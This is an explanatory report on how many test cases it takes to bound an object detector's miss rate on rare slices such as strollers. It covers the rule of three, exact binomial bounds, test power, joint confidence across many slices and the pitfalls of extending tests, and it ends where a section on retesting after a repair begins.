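# How many test cases it takes to bound failure rates on rare data slices

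## What a failure rate on a rare slice is

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a trained neural network, that finds people, vehicles and other things in camera images. Before a vehicle can rely on one, its engineers have to show that it fails rarely enough. They do this mainly by running the detector on cases whose right answer they know and counting the errors. Test sets contain so many common cases that the fraction the detector gets wrong is roughly its true failure rate on them. But a test set may contain only a handful of strollers, or of wheelchair users at night, and even if the detector gets every one right, that is weak evidence that it rarely fails on such cases.

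Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 300 strollers and it misses none. This result puts an upper bound on how often the detector can plausibly fail, but it doesn't prove that the detector never misses a stroller. A detector that misses one stroller in 300 on average would still pass such a test without an error more than a third of the time. How low the bound is, and whether it holds at all, depends on what the team counts as a miss and how it found its 300 cases.

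### Slices, misses and encounters

A slice is a defined subset of a system's inputs, such as strollers, pedestrians in wheelchairs or night scenes with glare. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), an early paper on finding slices by computer, used the word for parts of the data on which a model may perform poorly. Safety engineers often name the slices before looking at the data. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) starts from conditions in which missing a pedestrian would be dangerous, names the slices, and then looks for matching images. Naming a slice before seeing the results also has a statistical advantage. Anyone who searches hundreds of possible slices after a test will find some with striking results by luck alone, a danger the 2018 paper points out, and luck can also make a bad slice look good.

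A miss, or false negative, is a failure to detect an object that is present. Counting misses requires a rule for when an object has been detected. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and occlusion affect pedestrian detection, treats a pedestrian as detected only if two conditions are met. The area shared by the detector's box and the true box must be at least half of the total area they cover together, and the detector's confidence score must reach a cutoff. Raising the cutoff can only add misses. The study calculates a subgroup's miss rate by dividing its misses by the number of its members present. False alarms don't affect this rate, so measuring it for strollers requires only scenes that contain strollers.

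The miss rate is the long-run share of cases in a slice that the system misses. In the stroller team's test, the system missed none of the 300 strollers, but its miss rate is still unknown because that rate covers all the strollers the car will meet. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes the same distinction for language models. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that the uncertainty about the wider population is larger because the choice of questions adds to it.

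An encounter is one meeting with one object, however many video frames record it. If a camera takes ten frames a second and has a stroller in view for three seconds, it records thirty frames of one encounter. The 300 strollers in the example are 300 encounters. The team must also decide when an encounter counts as missed. A detector that finds the stroller only in the last few frames, too late for the car to brake, has missed it for most safety purposes.

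Finally, the target rate is the highest miss rate that the safety claim allows. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example target of 0.002, or two failures in 1,000, for a component that recognises stop signs. In this example, a missed sign counts as a failure only if the component also gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. In a real project, engineers would derive the target from the risk allowed for the whole vehicle.

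### Why the overall average is little help

Suppose that strollers make up one in 10,000 of a car's pedestrian encounters, and that the detector misses 0.1% of all other pedestrians. A random test set of 100,000 encounters will contain about ten strollers and produce about 100 misses of other pedestrians. If the detector misses half of all strollers, that adds five misses and raises the overall miss rate from 0.100% to 0.105%. The total number of misses varies by about ten between test sets of this size through chance alone, so the extra five would be too few to notice.

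Failure rates can differ widely between groups. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a fairness test of pedestrian detectors on four datasets, found that the miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Every detector had a statistically significant gap in that direction.

An average can meet the target while one group faces twice the permitted risk. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing obstacle detection for trains, gives an invented example in which the system may miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system appears to comply. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to hold for each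 group separately, which means testers have to prove it for each group.

That requires test cases from the group, and ordinary data collection yields few. Of the 1,000 driving images that Hüger examined, image statistics flagged two as night scenes and three as glare. Choosing the 200 riskiest images for closer study did not help much, because they included both night scenes but none of the glare images, and selection cannot add cases that the pool lacks. Hüger therefore proposes that evaluators keep reporting the measured result but also state which slices have too little data. This is a sound reporting rule, but it does not specify how much data would be enough.

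### The model behind the calculations

The usual model of a test is simple. Each test is a draw from the slice as it occurs in use, and it ends in a detection or a miss. The chance of a miss is the same on every draw, and no draw affects another. Statisticians call such tests Bernoulli trials, and the textbook example is repeated tosses of one biased coin. The model is much older than neural networks and is used for many kinds of equipment. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, applies it to instruments that detect radioactive material. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars, with each mile driven as one trial. It says the assumptions may not hold but defends the model as an acceptable approximation in many practical situations.

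A trained detector normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image, which is why, as Kläs and colleagues explain, existing safety standards set no failure probabilities for software. The chance comes from the input, because some stroller images will make the detector fail, others will not, and nobody knows which kind it will receive next. The miss rate is the probability that the next stroller image is one that makes it fail.

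Strollers also don't all have to be equally hard to detect. If a tenth of stroller encounters happen at night, and the detector misses 2% of those and 0.1% of the rest, then a randomly drawn encounter has a 0.29% chance of ending in a miss, and the statistical model can use that rate. The result then applies to that mix of encounters, so a claim about strollers at night requires testing them as a separate slice. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the inputs until the failure rate is probably equal within each class, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. The detector must also stay the same throughout testing, but developers of self-driving cars typically update them during road testing.

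Three assumptions carry most of the weight: independence, representative sampling and correct labels.

*Independence* fails when tests share a cause of success or failure, as they would if the team had filmed all 300 strollers on one street on one sunny afternoon. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what assessors may conclude when a system, such as a nuclear power plant's protection system, shows no failures in testing. They compared the standard calculation, which assumes independence, with one that allows for doubt about it. Their analysis suggests that the standard calculation can be extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test without a failure.

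*Representative sampling* fails when the team collects strollers where they are easy to find, such as in parks by day, but the car will meet many of them at dusk between parked vans. Software testers call the correct mix of cases the operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to have the same probability of appearing in the test as in real operation. Wiesbrock illustrates the effect of the mix with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the numbers reversed measures 86%. For the actual proportions of the two animals in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Within the stroller slice, distance, weather, light and occlusion should also vary as they do in use.

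Leaving a condition out of the test is worse than including it in the wrong proportion. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a stop-sign recogniser on a standard German collection of traffic-sign images and found that it missed 3.33% of the signs. The images included no snow, and when the researchers added it artificially, the miss rate rose to 32.6%. Artificial snow is a poor substitute for real snow, so 32.6% should not be taken as the miss rate on snowy roads, but the increase is enough to show that the 3.33% figure does not apply there. Training images are also unsuitable for the test, because a detector tends to do better on them than on new images.

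*Correct labels* are missing when, for example, the annotators overlooked the same half-hidden stroller as the detector, so the test doesn't record a miss. Kläs and colleagues calculate the effect of such errors in their stop-sign example. With 100,000 test images, a target failure rate of 0.002 and a required confidence of 99.99%, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and, in the worst case, each wrong label hides a real failure, the limit drops to fewer than 64, because the hidden failures account for half of the permitted failure rate.

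### What a 95% upper confidence bound guarantees

If the model holds, the team can turn its test result into an upper confidence bound. At 95% confidence, the method for computing this bound gives a value below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. For 300 tests without a failure, a table in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for zero-failure tests, gives a bound of 0.99%. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests, gives nearly the same result, 1%. The team may therefore claim that the miss rate on strollers is no more than about 1%. If the safety claim allows only one miss in 1,000, this bound is ten times too high, even though the test found no misses.

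The 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests, not the probability that this detector's miss rate is below 0.99%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes a confidence procedure, which is random and has a known success rate, from the confidence interval it produces on one occasion, which is fixed and either contains the truth or does not.

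If 1,000 detectors each miss exactly 1% of strollers and each is tested on 300 strollers, about 49 will finish without a miss. The bound for every one of these will be 0.99%, just below the true rate. The guarantee still holds, because the bound is too low in under 5% of all the tests, even though it is wrong for every detector with a clean record. If all 1,000 detectors missed only one stroller in 10,000, the bound would be right every time. The probability that a particular clean result comes from a safe detector therefore depends on what sort of detectors are tested, and the test data do not contain that information. Calculating this probability requires a further assumption about the detectors, which statisticians call a prior distribution.

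Even specialists often make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made practically no difference. The ASTM standard is itself inconsistent, since its definitions tie confidence to the long run of repeated samples, but its section on use equates confidence with the probability that the unknown rate is no higher than the bound. This matters for a safety argument because a reader who takes the figure for a 95% chance of safety may use it in a risk calculation where it does not belong.

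*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, stresses that the 95% guarantee also requires every assumption behind the calculation to be correct, including random sampling. Some faults can be corrected if their size is known. When inspectors overlook some failures but never report false ones, the ASTM formula divides the bound by the share of failures they catch. If the people checking the stroller test would recognise only four misses in five, 0.99% becomes 1.24%. If the test strollers all come from one park on a sunny afternoon, no comparable correction is possible unless one knows how the omitted conditions affect the detector.

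A two-sided interval has a lower and an upper limit and divides the permitted 5% of errors between them. A safety claim concerns only whether the miss rate is too high, so this report uses one-sided bounds from here on, which assign the whole 5% to the upper limit. Lu notes that, for one common method, combining a lower and an upper bound at the same level gives a two-sided interval with twice the error rate, so two one-sided 95% bounds make a 90% interval. With the usual exact method, the one-sided 95% upper bound for the 300 strollers is 0.99%, while the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1.22%.

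## What a test with no failures, or only a few, proves

### Deriving the rule of three

The bound of 0.99% for 300 strollers without a miss comes from a calculation short enough for a pocket calculator. Let p be the miss rate and n the number of independent tests. The detector finds any one stroller with probability 1 − p, so it finds all n of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

This probability falls as the miss rate rises. A detector that misses 0.1% of strollers will get through 300 of them without a miss 74% of the time. At a miss rate of 0.5% the figure is 22%, and at 2% it is only 0.2%. A clean test, meaning one with no failures, is therefore strong evidence against a miss rate of 2% and almost no evidence against 0.1%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability of a clean test has dropped to 5%:

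(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and solving for p gives the exact answer:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 300th root of 0.05 is 0.99006, and subtracting it from 1 gives a bound of 0.99%. If the true miss rate is higher than that, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 cases is less than 5%, so the method gives too low a bound in at most 5% of tests.

The rule of three is a shortcut to the same answer. Taking natural logarithms of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Since n × p is also the expected number of failures in n tests, a test with no failures rules out, at 95% confidence, any miss rate that would have produced more than three failures on average.

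Both approximations push the result up slightly, so 3/n is always a little higher than the exact bound. The difference matters only in small tests:

| Clean tests | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Excess over the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Some statisticians have tried to improve on the shortcut. In an exchange of letters, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), Browne and Eddings each suggested an alternative. Browne's is 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from three tests upwards. In most small tests, however, it is slightly too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety claim. Browne also wrote the exact formula with 0.95 instead of 0.05, an error pointed out in the reply. For the 300 strollers,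 the wrong formula would give a bound of 0.017%, nearly 60 times too low. Any spreadsheet can now compute the exact bound, so the shortcut is perhaps most useful for catching errors of this kind.

Eddings preferred to compare how well different miss rates explain the result. A detector that never misses would always produce a clean test, and one whose miss rate equals the 95% bound would do so one time in 20. The bound is therefore the miss rate at which a clean result is 20 times less probable than with a perfect detector. Eddings mentions 8 and 32 as typical choices for this ratio. For 300 strollers, they give limits of 0.69% and 1.15%, so the choice of 95% changes the limit somewhat, but not its order of magnitude.

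### A rule from medicine

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to analysing drug safety evidence, describes the rule's origin as unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Later authors usually cite a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline with no fatal accidents.

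Twelve years later, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery. Surgeons were publishing series of operations with no deaths or no complications at all. Eypasch and colleagues checked well-known reports on appendix and gallbladder removal for injuries to a major blood vessel in which the patient loses a limb or dies. None of the reports contained such an injury, but the upper bounds on its rate ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. By the rule of three, a bound of 12% means a series of only about 25 patients. One report had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements "premature or even irresponsible" when they rested on a single study.

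Engineers can make the same mistake. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a speaker called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site. That record gives no bound on the failure rate without the number of joints and their years of service.

Jovanovic and Levy (1997) examined how well the rule holds in small samples and derived a version that gives a probability. They assumed that, before the test, every failure rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely. After n clean tests, the rate then has a 95% probability of being below about 3/(n + 1), which is almost the same as the confidence bound. Reading a confidence bound as a probability is a common mistake, but here it gives roughly the right figure if one accepts the starting assumption.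 Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reject this assumption because it implies a 50% chance that the failure rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe of a medical product about to enter use, or of a pedestrian detector. A more realistic assumption can lower the figure a great deal, but whoever uses it has to justify it.

The rule also works for subgroups, and the drug-safety guide mentions age and sex as examples. Applying it to a subgroup means counting only the tests in that subgroup. If 30 of the 300 strollers appeared at night, the bound for strollers at night is 9.5%, compared with 0.99% for all strollers.

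### When the test finds failures

Suppose that the detector had missed one of the 300 strollers. The observed fraction would be 0.33%, and the rule of three would no longer apply. The reasoning behind it still does. The bound is now the miss rate at which a result this good or better, meaning one miss or none, would happen only 5% of the time. For k failures in n tests, it is the value of p that solves

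Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly i failures. The factor p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) is the probability that i particular tests fail and the others succeed, and C(n, i) counts the ways to choose which i tests those are. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which gives the equation already solved. For larger k there is no such simple formula, but the solution is the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute at once.

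Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. Statisticians call the result exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. The main argument for it, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), is that its true confidence level never falls below the stated one. Some regulators insist on it for that reason, though the bound is often higher than it needs to be. In AI governance, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, lists binomial bounds among the established methods it builds on.

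For 300 strollers, the exact bound is 0.99% with no misses, 1.57% with one, 2.08% with two and 2.56% with three. A simple rule again comes close. NIST's handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability* has a table of multipliers for testing equipment that fails at a constant average rate. An engineer multiplies the required average time between failures by the number in the table to get the length of the test. At 95% confidence, the multipliers are 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. When the failure rate is low, dividing the multiplier by the number of cases approximates the bound for a counted test. For one miss in 300 strollers, the bound is about 4.74/300, or 1.58%.

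The first failure adds 1.74 to the multiplier, and later ones add slightly less. One failure therefore raises the bound by more than half, but the test is still useful. As failures accumulate, the bound becomes a smaller multiple of the observed failure rate. It is about 2.6 times that rate after three failures and about 1.4 times after 30 failures in a test of several thousand cases.

Planning for zero failures makes little sense if the system is likely to fail during the test. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned a main group of 1,250 patients. The researchers noted that if none of them had a liver problem, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver problems among such patients, in which case the chance of seeing none was about one in nine million. With 16 events,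 the bound would be about 19 per 1,000, eight times as high. The researchers sensibly added a comparison group to tell whether patients given the drug had more liver problems than others.

The team must also decide before testing how many misses to allow. Suppose it wants to show a miss rate below 1% and plans 299 tests with no misses. It sees one miss, so it extends the test to 473 cases, which would have been enough if it had allowed one miss from the start. Either plan alone would pass a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% no more than 5% of the time. A team willing to switch from the first plan to the second gives that detector two ways to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time. Extending the test after every further miss raises the error rate again. A team that retrains the detector on the missed stroller and keeps counting has the same problem, and its earlier results also belong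 to a different detector.

### How many tests a target rate requires

Running the calculation backwards gives the size of the test. For a clean test, n is ln 0.05 divided by ln(1 − p), rounded up, where p is now the target rate. When the plan allows failures, n is the smallest number of tests for which the exact bound is no higher than the target. The results are:

| Target rate | No failures, 95% | One failure, 95% | Three failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 99% | Three failures, 99% |
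|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 | 90 | 130 | 198 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 | 459 | 662 | 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 | 4,603 | 6,636 | 10,042 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 77,535 | 46,050 | 66,381 | 100,448 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 474,385 | 775,364 | 460,515 | 663,833 | 1,004,509 |

The stroller team's 300 clean tests are just enough to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 1%. If the safety claim allows one miss in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 clean tests, so it must find another 2,695 strollers and miss none. The stop-sign component, with its target of 0.002, needs 1,497 clean tests.

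Collecting that many cases can be far harder than testing them. If strollers make up one in 10,000 pedestrian encounters, as in the earlier example, a randomly collected test set would need about 30 million encounters to include 2,995 strollers. For a target failure rate of 0.001%, it would need about three billion.

Published tables sometimes give larger numbers because they use two-sided intervals. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, a handout for a British Standards Institution study day, says that 350 clean cases are needed to be fairly sure of a rate below 1%. Bland's interval puts 2.5% above the upper limit, where a one-sided interval puts 5%. The 350 comes from a table rounded to two digits, and the unrounded calculation gives 368. The type of interval matters when comparing test plans because it alone can change the number of tests by almost a quarter.

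Reducing the target miss rate tenfold requires ten times as many test cases, because a test provides evidence against a miss rate only if a detector with that rate would probably have failed during it. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a detector exactly at the target rate would fail about three times on average. That takes about 300 cases for a target of one miss in 100, and about 3,000 for one in 1,000. No formula can avoid this scaling when the only evidence is a count of failures in independent test cases.

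Cutting the permitted error, which is one minus the confidence level, takes far fewer extra tests than cutting the target failure rate by the same factor. For a test with no failures, the required number of tests is proportional to the logarithm of one over the permitted error. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for medical researchers, recommends leaving the confidence level as a variable in the formula, since a small early study may need a level other than 95%. For a target of 1%, 90% confidence takes 230 clean tests, 99% takes 459, 99.9% takes 688 and 99.99% takes 917. Each tenfold cut in the permitted error adds about 229 tests.

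A team that tests 20 slices at 95% confidence each should not be surprised if one of the 20 bounds is too low. To be 95% confident in all of them together, it can test each slice at 99.75% confidence. For a target failure rate of 0.1%, that raises the number of test cases each slice needs, with no failures, from 2,995 to 5,989. This doubles the work, but having 20 slices to fill instead of one already multiplies it by 20. The extra confidence protects only against bad luck in the draw of test cases, not against an unrepresentative sample.

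At 95% confidence, a test that allows three failures requires about 2.6 times as many cases as one that allows none. Teams may still prefer the longer test, because a short one that allows no failures will often reject a system that is good enough. NIST's handbook calls these zero-failure tests less "fair" to the supplier.

### A bound is not a best estimate

Some researchers think that the rule of three makes systems look far more dangerous than they are. In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's own example, radiologists' usual contrast agent was known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent had been given to 167 patients without one. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one, while the observed fraction is zero. Winkler and colleagues ask whether a doctor choosing between the agents should use either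 number. The bound would count against the new agent mainly because few people had tried it, and zero would make it look perfectly safe for the same reason.

Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, proposed a number in between. They call the standard approaches to zero failures "unduly pessimistic". Their method uses the probability that a second test of the same size would produce more failures than the first. The rule of three gives the failure rate at which this probability is 95%. Quigley and Revie instead choose the probability that minimizes the largest expected error. After a test with no failures, their estimate is about 0.4/n. For 300 strollers, that is 0.13%, or about one miss in 750, which is less than a seventh of the rule-of-three bound. A detector with that miss rate would get through another test of 300 without a miss about two times in three.

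Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, tried the formula on hospital data. In one example, a national audit had found that 1% of deaths from sepsis were preventable. A hospital then changed its treatment and had no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 6%, too high to show any improvement. The new formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which Quigley and colleagues take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the risk were still 1%, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula also gives an estimate below 1% after any 41 patients in a row without a preventable death, whatever the hospital did.

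Quigley and colleagues say that they use the bound and the estimate "for different purposes", which is the best reply to the charge that the bound is too pessimistic. A safety claim needs a test that an unsafe system will rarely pass. If a team with a target of 0.1% accepted the detector as soon as the estimate reached the target, it would need only 400 tests without a miss instead of 2,995, but a detector with twice the permitted miss rate would pass 45% of the time. The estimate may well be closer to the truth on average, but that gives no protection against a detector whose true miss rate is higher than its estimate.

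The bound is the wrong number for other purposes, and someone who chooses it out of caution can end up being less cautious. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results and no known false alarms. The probability that she was ill depended on the test's false-alarm rate. Using the rule-of-three bound as that rate put the probability below 2%, while using zero made illness certain. They combined the test record with expert opinion and arrived at a probability of 5.3%. The bound would have made the illness look less likely, which is not the cautious choice for a parent.

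Bounds also become misleading when engineers add or average them. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining several pessimistic figures gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. If 20 equally common slices each have 300 clean tests, the average of their bounds is 1%, but the combined record of 6,000 tests without a failure bounds the average miss rate across all 20 slices at 0.05%. Engineers should therefore predict the total number of misses on the road from the combined record or from estimates, and keep the separate bounds for claims about individual slices.

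Ranking slices by their bounds has a related fault, which the drug-safety guide describes for side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on the market. Regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to classify how common these side effects are, which can make some look more frequent than they are. A perception team could meet the same problem if it had 30 clean tests on wheelchair users and ten misses in 300 tests on strollers. The bound is 9.5% for wheelchair users and 5.6% for strollers, so a ranking by bounds would put wheelchair users first, even though all the misses so far are of strollers. The team needs to improve its detector on strollers and run more tests on wheelchair users.

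## How often a good system passes, and which interval formulas hold up

The test sizes calculated so far limit the risk of accepting a bad detector, but a good detector can also fail these tests. Statisticians call a good detector's probability of passing the power of the test. If the test allows no misses, a detector passes with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is now its true miss rate.

The smallest test for the 0.1% target requires a detector to find all 2,995 strollers. A detector that misses 0.05% of strollers, half the target rate, passes only 22% of the time, because it misses 1.5 of the 2,995 on average. Even a detector that misses 0.01%, a tenth of the target rate, fails 26% of the time.

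### Allowing some misses

A longer test that allows a few misses rejects fewer good detectors. Each plan in this table passes a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% at most 5% of the time:

| Misses allowed | Tests | Chance of passing at 0.05% | At 0.02% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 93% | 99% |

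For the detector ten times better than required, allowing two misses takes about twice as many tests and cuts the chance of wrongly failing it from 26% to 3%. The detector only twice as good as required would pass less than half the time, even under the longest of these plans.

Engineers can also choose a test size that gives them the chance of passing they want. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) did this in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* for an imaginary car that drives along a straight road and brakes for stationary objects. The perception system fails if it judges an object to be farther away than the distance at which the car has to brake. The team wants to show that this happens in fewer than one case in 1,000, and it believes the true rate is half that. For an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence, it needs 19,439 test cases, 6.5 times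 as many as in the zero-failure test. The system can fail up to 12 cases and still pass, and if it is as good as the team believes, it would fail about ten.

The same study shows how to divide an error allowance between two kinds of data. The risk of a collision depends on how often perception fails and how often objects lie in the road, and either estimate could be wrong. Suppose the team accepts a total error of 10% and wants to show that there is less than one object per 1,000 km, again believing that the true rate is half the limit. If it allows 5% for each claim, it needs 19,439 perception tests and about 19,400 km of road observations. If it allows 8% for perception and 2% for the road, it needs 15,922 tests and about 26,500 km. The uneven split is better if road observations are cheap and labelled perception tests are expensive.

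These calculations depend heavily on a guess about the true miss rate. For an 80% chance of passing with a target of 0.1%, a detector ten times better than required needs 4,742 tests, one five times better needs 6,294, and one only 10% better needs roughly 600,000. A team with a barely adequate detector will probably save money by improving it before the test. A small pilot study can improve the guess, but the team should keep the pilot cases out of the final count, because otherwise it would be choosing the length of the test after seeing some of the results.

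### Many slices at once

At a joint confidence of 95%, 20 slices need 5,989 clean tests each instead of 2,995, or about 6/p instead of 3/p, where p is the target rate. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the general formula. They study categories that have not yet appeared in a sample, such as species or mutations, but the mathematics also fits slices in which no miss has appeared. With M categories, n tests of each and a permitted error of α, the bound for all the categories with a count of zero is

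ln(M/α) / n

The number of slices counts only through its logarithm. At 95% confidence, 100 slices need about 7.6/p tests each and 1,000 slices about 9.9/p.

Colombi and colleagues warn against correcting only for the categories with a count of zero. Suppose that all 20 slices have a miss rate just above 3/n. Each then has about a 5% chance of showing no misses, and there is about a 38% chance that exactly one of them will show none. A team that corrects for that slice alone will report a bound of 3/n, which is too low, so its error rate is 38% instead of 5%. The correction has to include every slice that could have shown no misses.

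The bigger difficulty is the chance of passing. Imagine a detector that is ten times better than the target on every one of the 20 slices. It passes each zero-failure test of 5,989 cases 55% of the time, and all 20 only about six times in a million. Even with the shorter tests of 2,995 cases, it passes all 20 only once in 400 attempts. The table shows how quickly this improves when the plan allows a few misses in each slice, with test sizes rounded to the nearest hundred:

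| Misses allowed per slice | Tests per slice at 95% | Chance that all 20 pass | Tests per slice at 99.75% | Chance that all 20 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.25% | 6,000 | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 18% | 8,200 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 59% | 10,100 | 18% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 85% | 11,900 | 51% |
| 4 | 9,200 | 95% | 13,600 | 78% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 98% | 15,200 | 91% |

Which half of the table applies depends on the decision that follows the test. If the team will release the detector only when all 20 slices pass, 95% confidence per slice is enough. A detector whose failure rate exceeds the target on any slice would be released at most 5% of the time, because it would have to pass the test for that slice. If the team will instead make separate claims about whichever slices pass, it needs 99.75% confidence per slice, because each of the 20 tests could then produce a false claim.

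A plan for many slices should therefore allow some misses from the start, and should choose how many based on the chance that every slice passes. If all 20 slices must pass with up to three misses each, the plan needs about 155,000 test cases in total. A team that cannot collect that many might instead make a separate claim about each slice. With 5,989 tests per slice and no misses allowed, the detector in the example would pass about 11 of the 20 slices on average, and the car could avoid the conditions in the other nine until a further test. Pooling results across slices can reduce the number of tests, but it requires extra assumptions about how similar the slices are.

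### Testing until the result looks good

A team whose good detector has just failed will want to continue the test, but this makes it easier for a bad detector to pass. A detector exactly at the target failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test. That chance rises to 7.6% if the team is prepared to extend the test after the first miss, and to about 11% if it is also prepared to extend it after a second and a third. With no limit on the length of the test, the detector is certain to pass eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random totals stray from their average. Chance will eventually bring the bound below the target, and the team will stop the test then.

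Restarting the count from zero after a failure does not help, because any system will eventually pass if its owner repeats the test often enough. Littlewood and Wright (1997) make this point in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, which discusses a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The test had to show, at 99% confidence, that the program failed at most once in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. A program exactly at that limit has a 1% chance of passing a single run, but almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of ten.

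The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests and permitted misses in advance and accept the result. A team that wants to check the results along the way can plan the checks and divide the error allowance equally among them. With four checks, each uses a 98.75% confidence level, and passing at the first check takes 4,380 tests without a miss instead of 2,995.

Some bounds remain valid whenever the team decides to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs one for developers who test an AI agent until they feel ready to release it. It limits the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, which is different from a miss rate. Developers can check the bound after every session without weakening the guarantee. On records of real coding sessions,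 it was tighter than a standard bound that is valid only if checked once.

Such bounds are based on a betting game. In a simple version for miss rates, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Each detection increases the gambler's money by 0.09%, and each miss reduces it to a tenth. If the true miss rate is exactly 0.1%, the gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the money will ever reach 20 dollars is at most one in 20. If the true rate is higher, the chance is smaller. The team can therefore stop testing as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars and claim a miss rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

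With no misses, reaching 20 dollars takes 3,327 tests, about 11% more than the fixed plan. Each miss adds about 2,560 tests. A detector ten times better than the target always reaches 20 dollars eventually, after an average of about 4,500 tests, fewer than the 6,294 in the fixed plan with two misses. But a detector only twice as good as the target has about an even chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, because the gambler loses so much money on each miss. A team that expects such a detector should choose a smaller bet before testing starts.

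### Testing again after a repair

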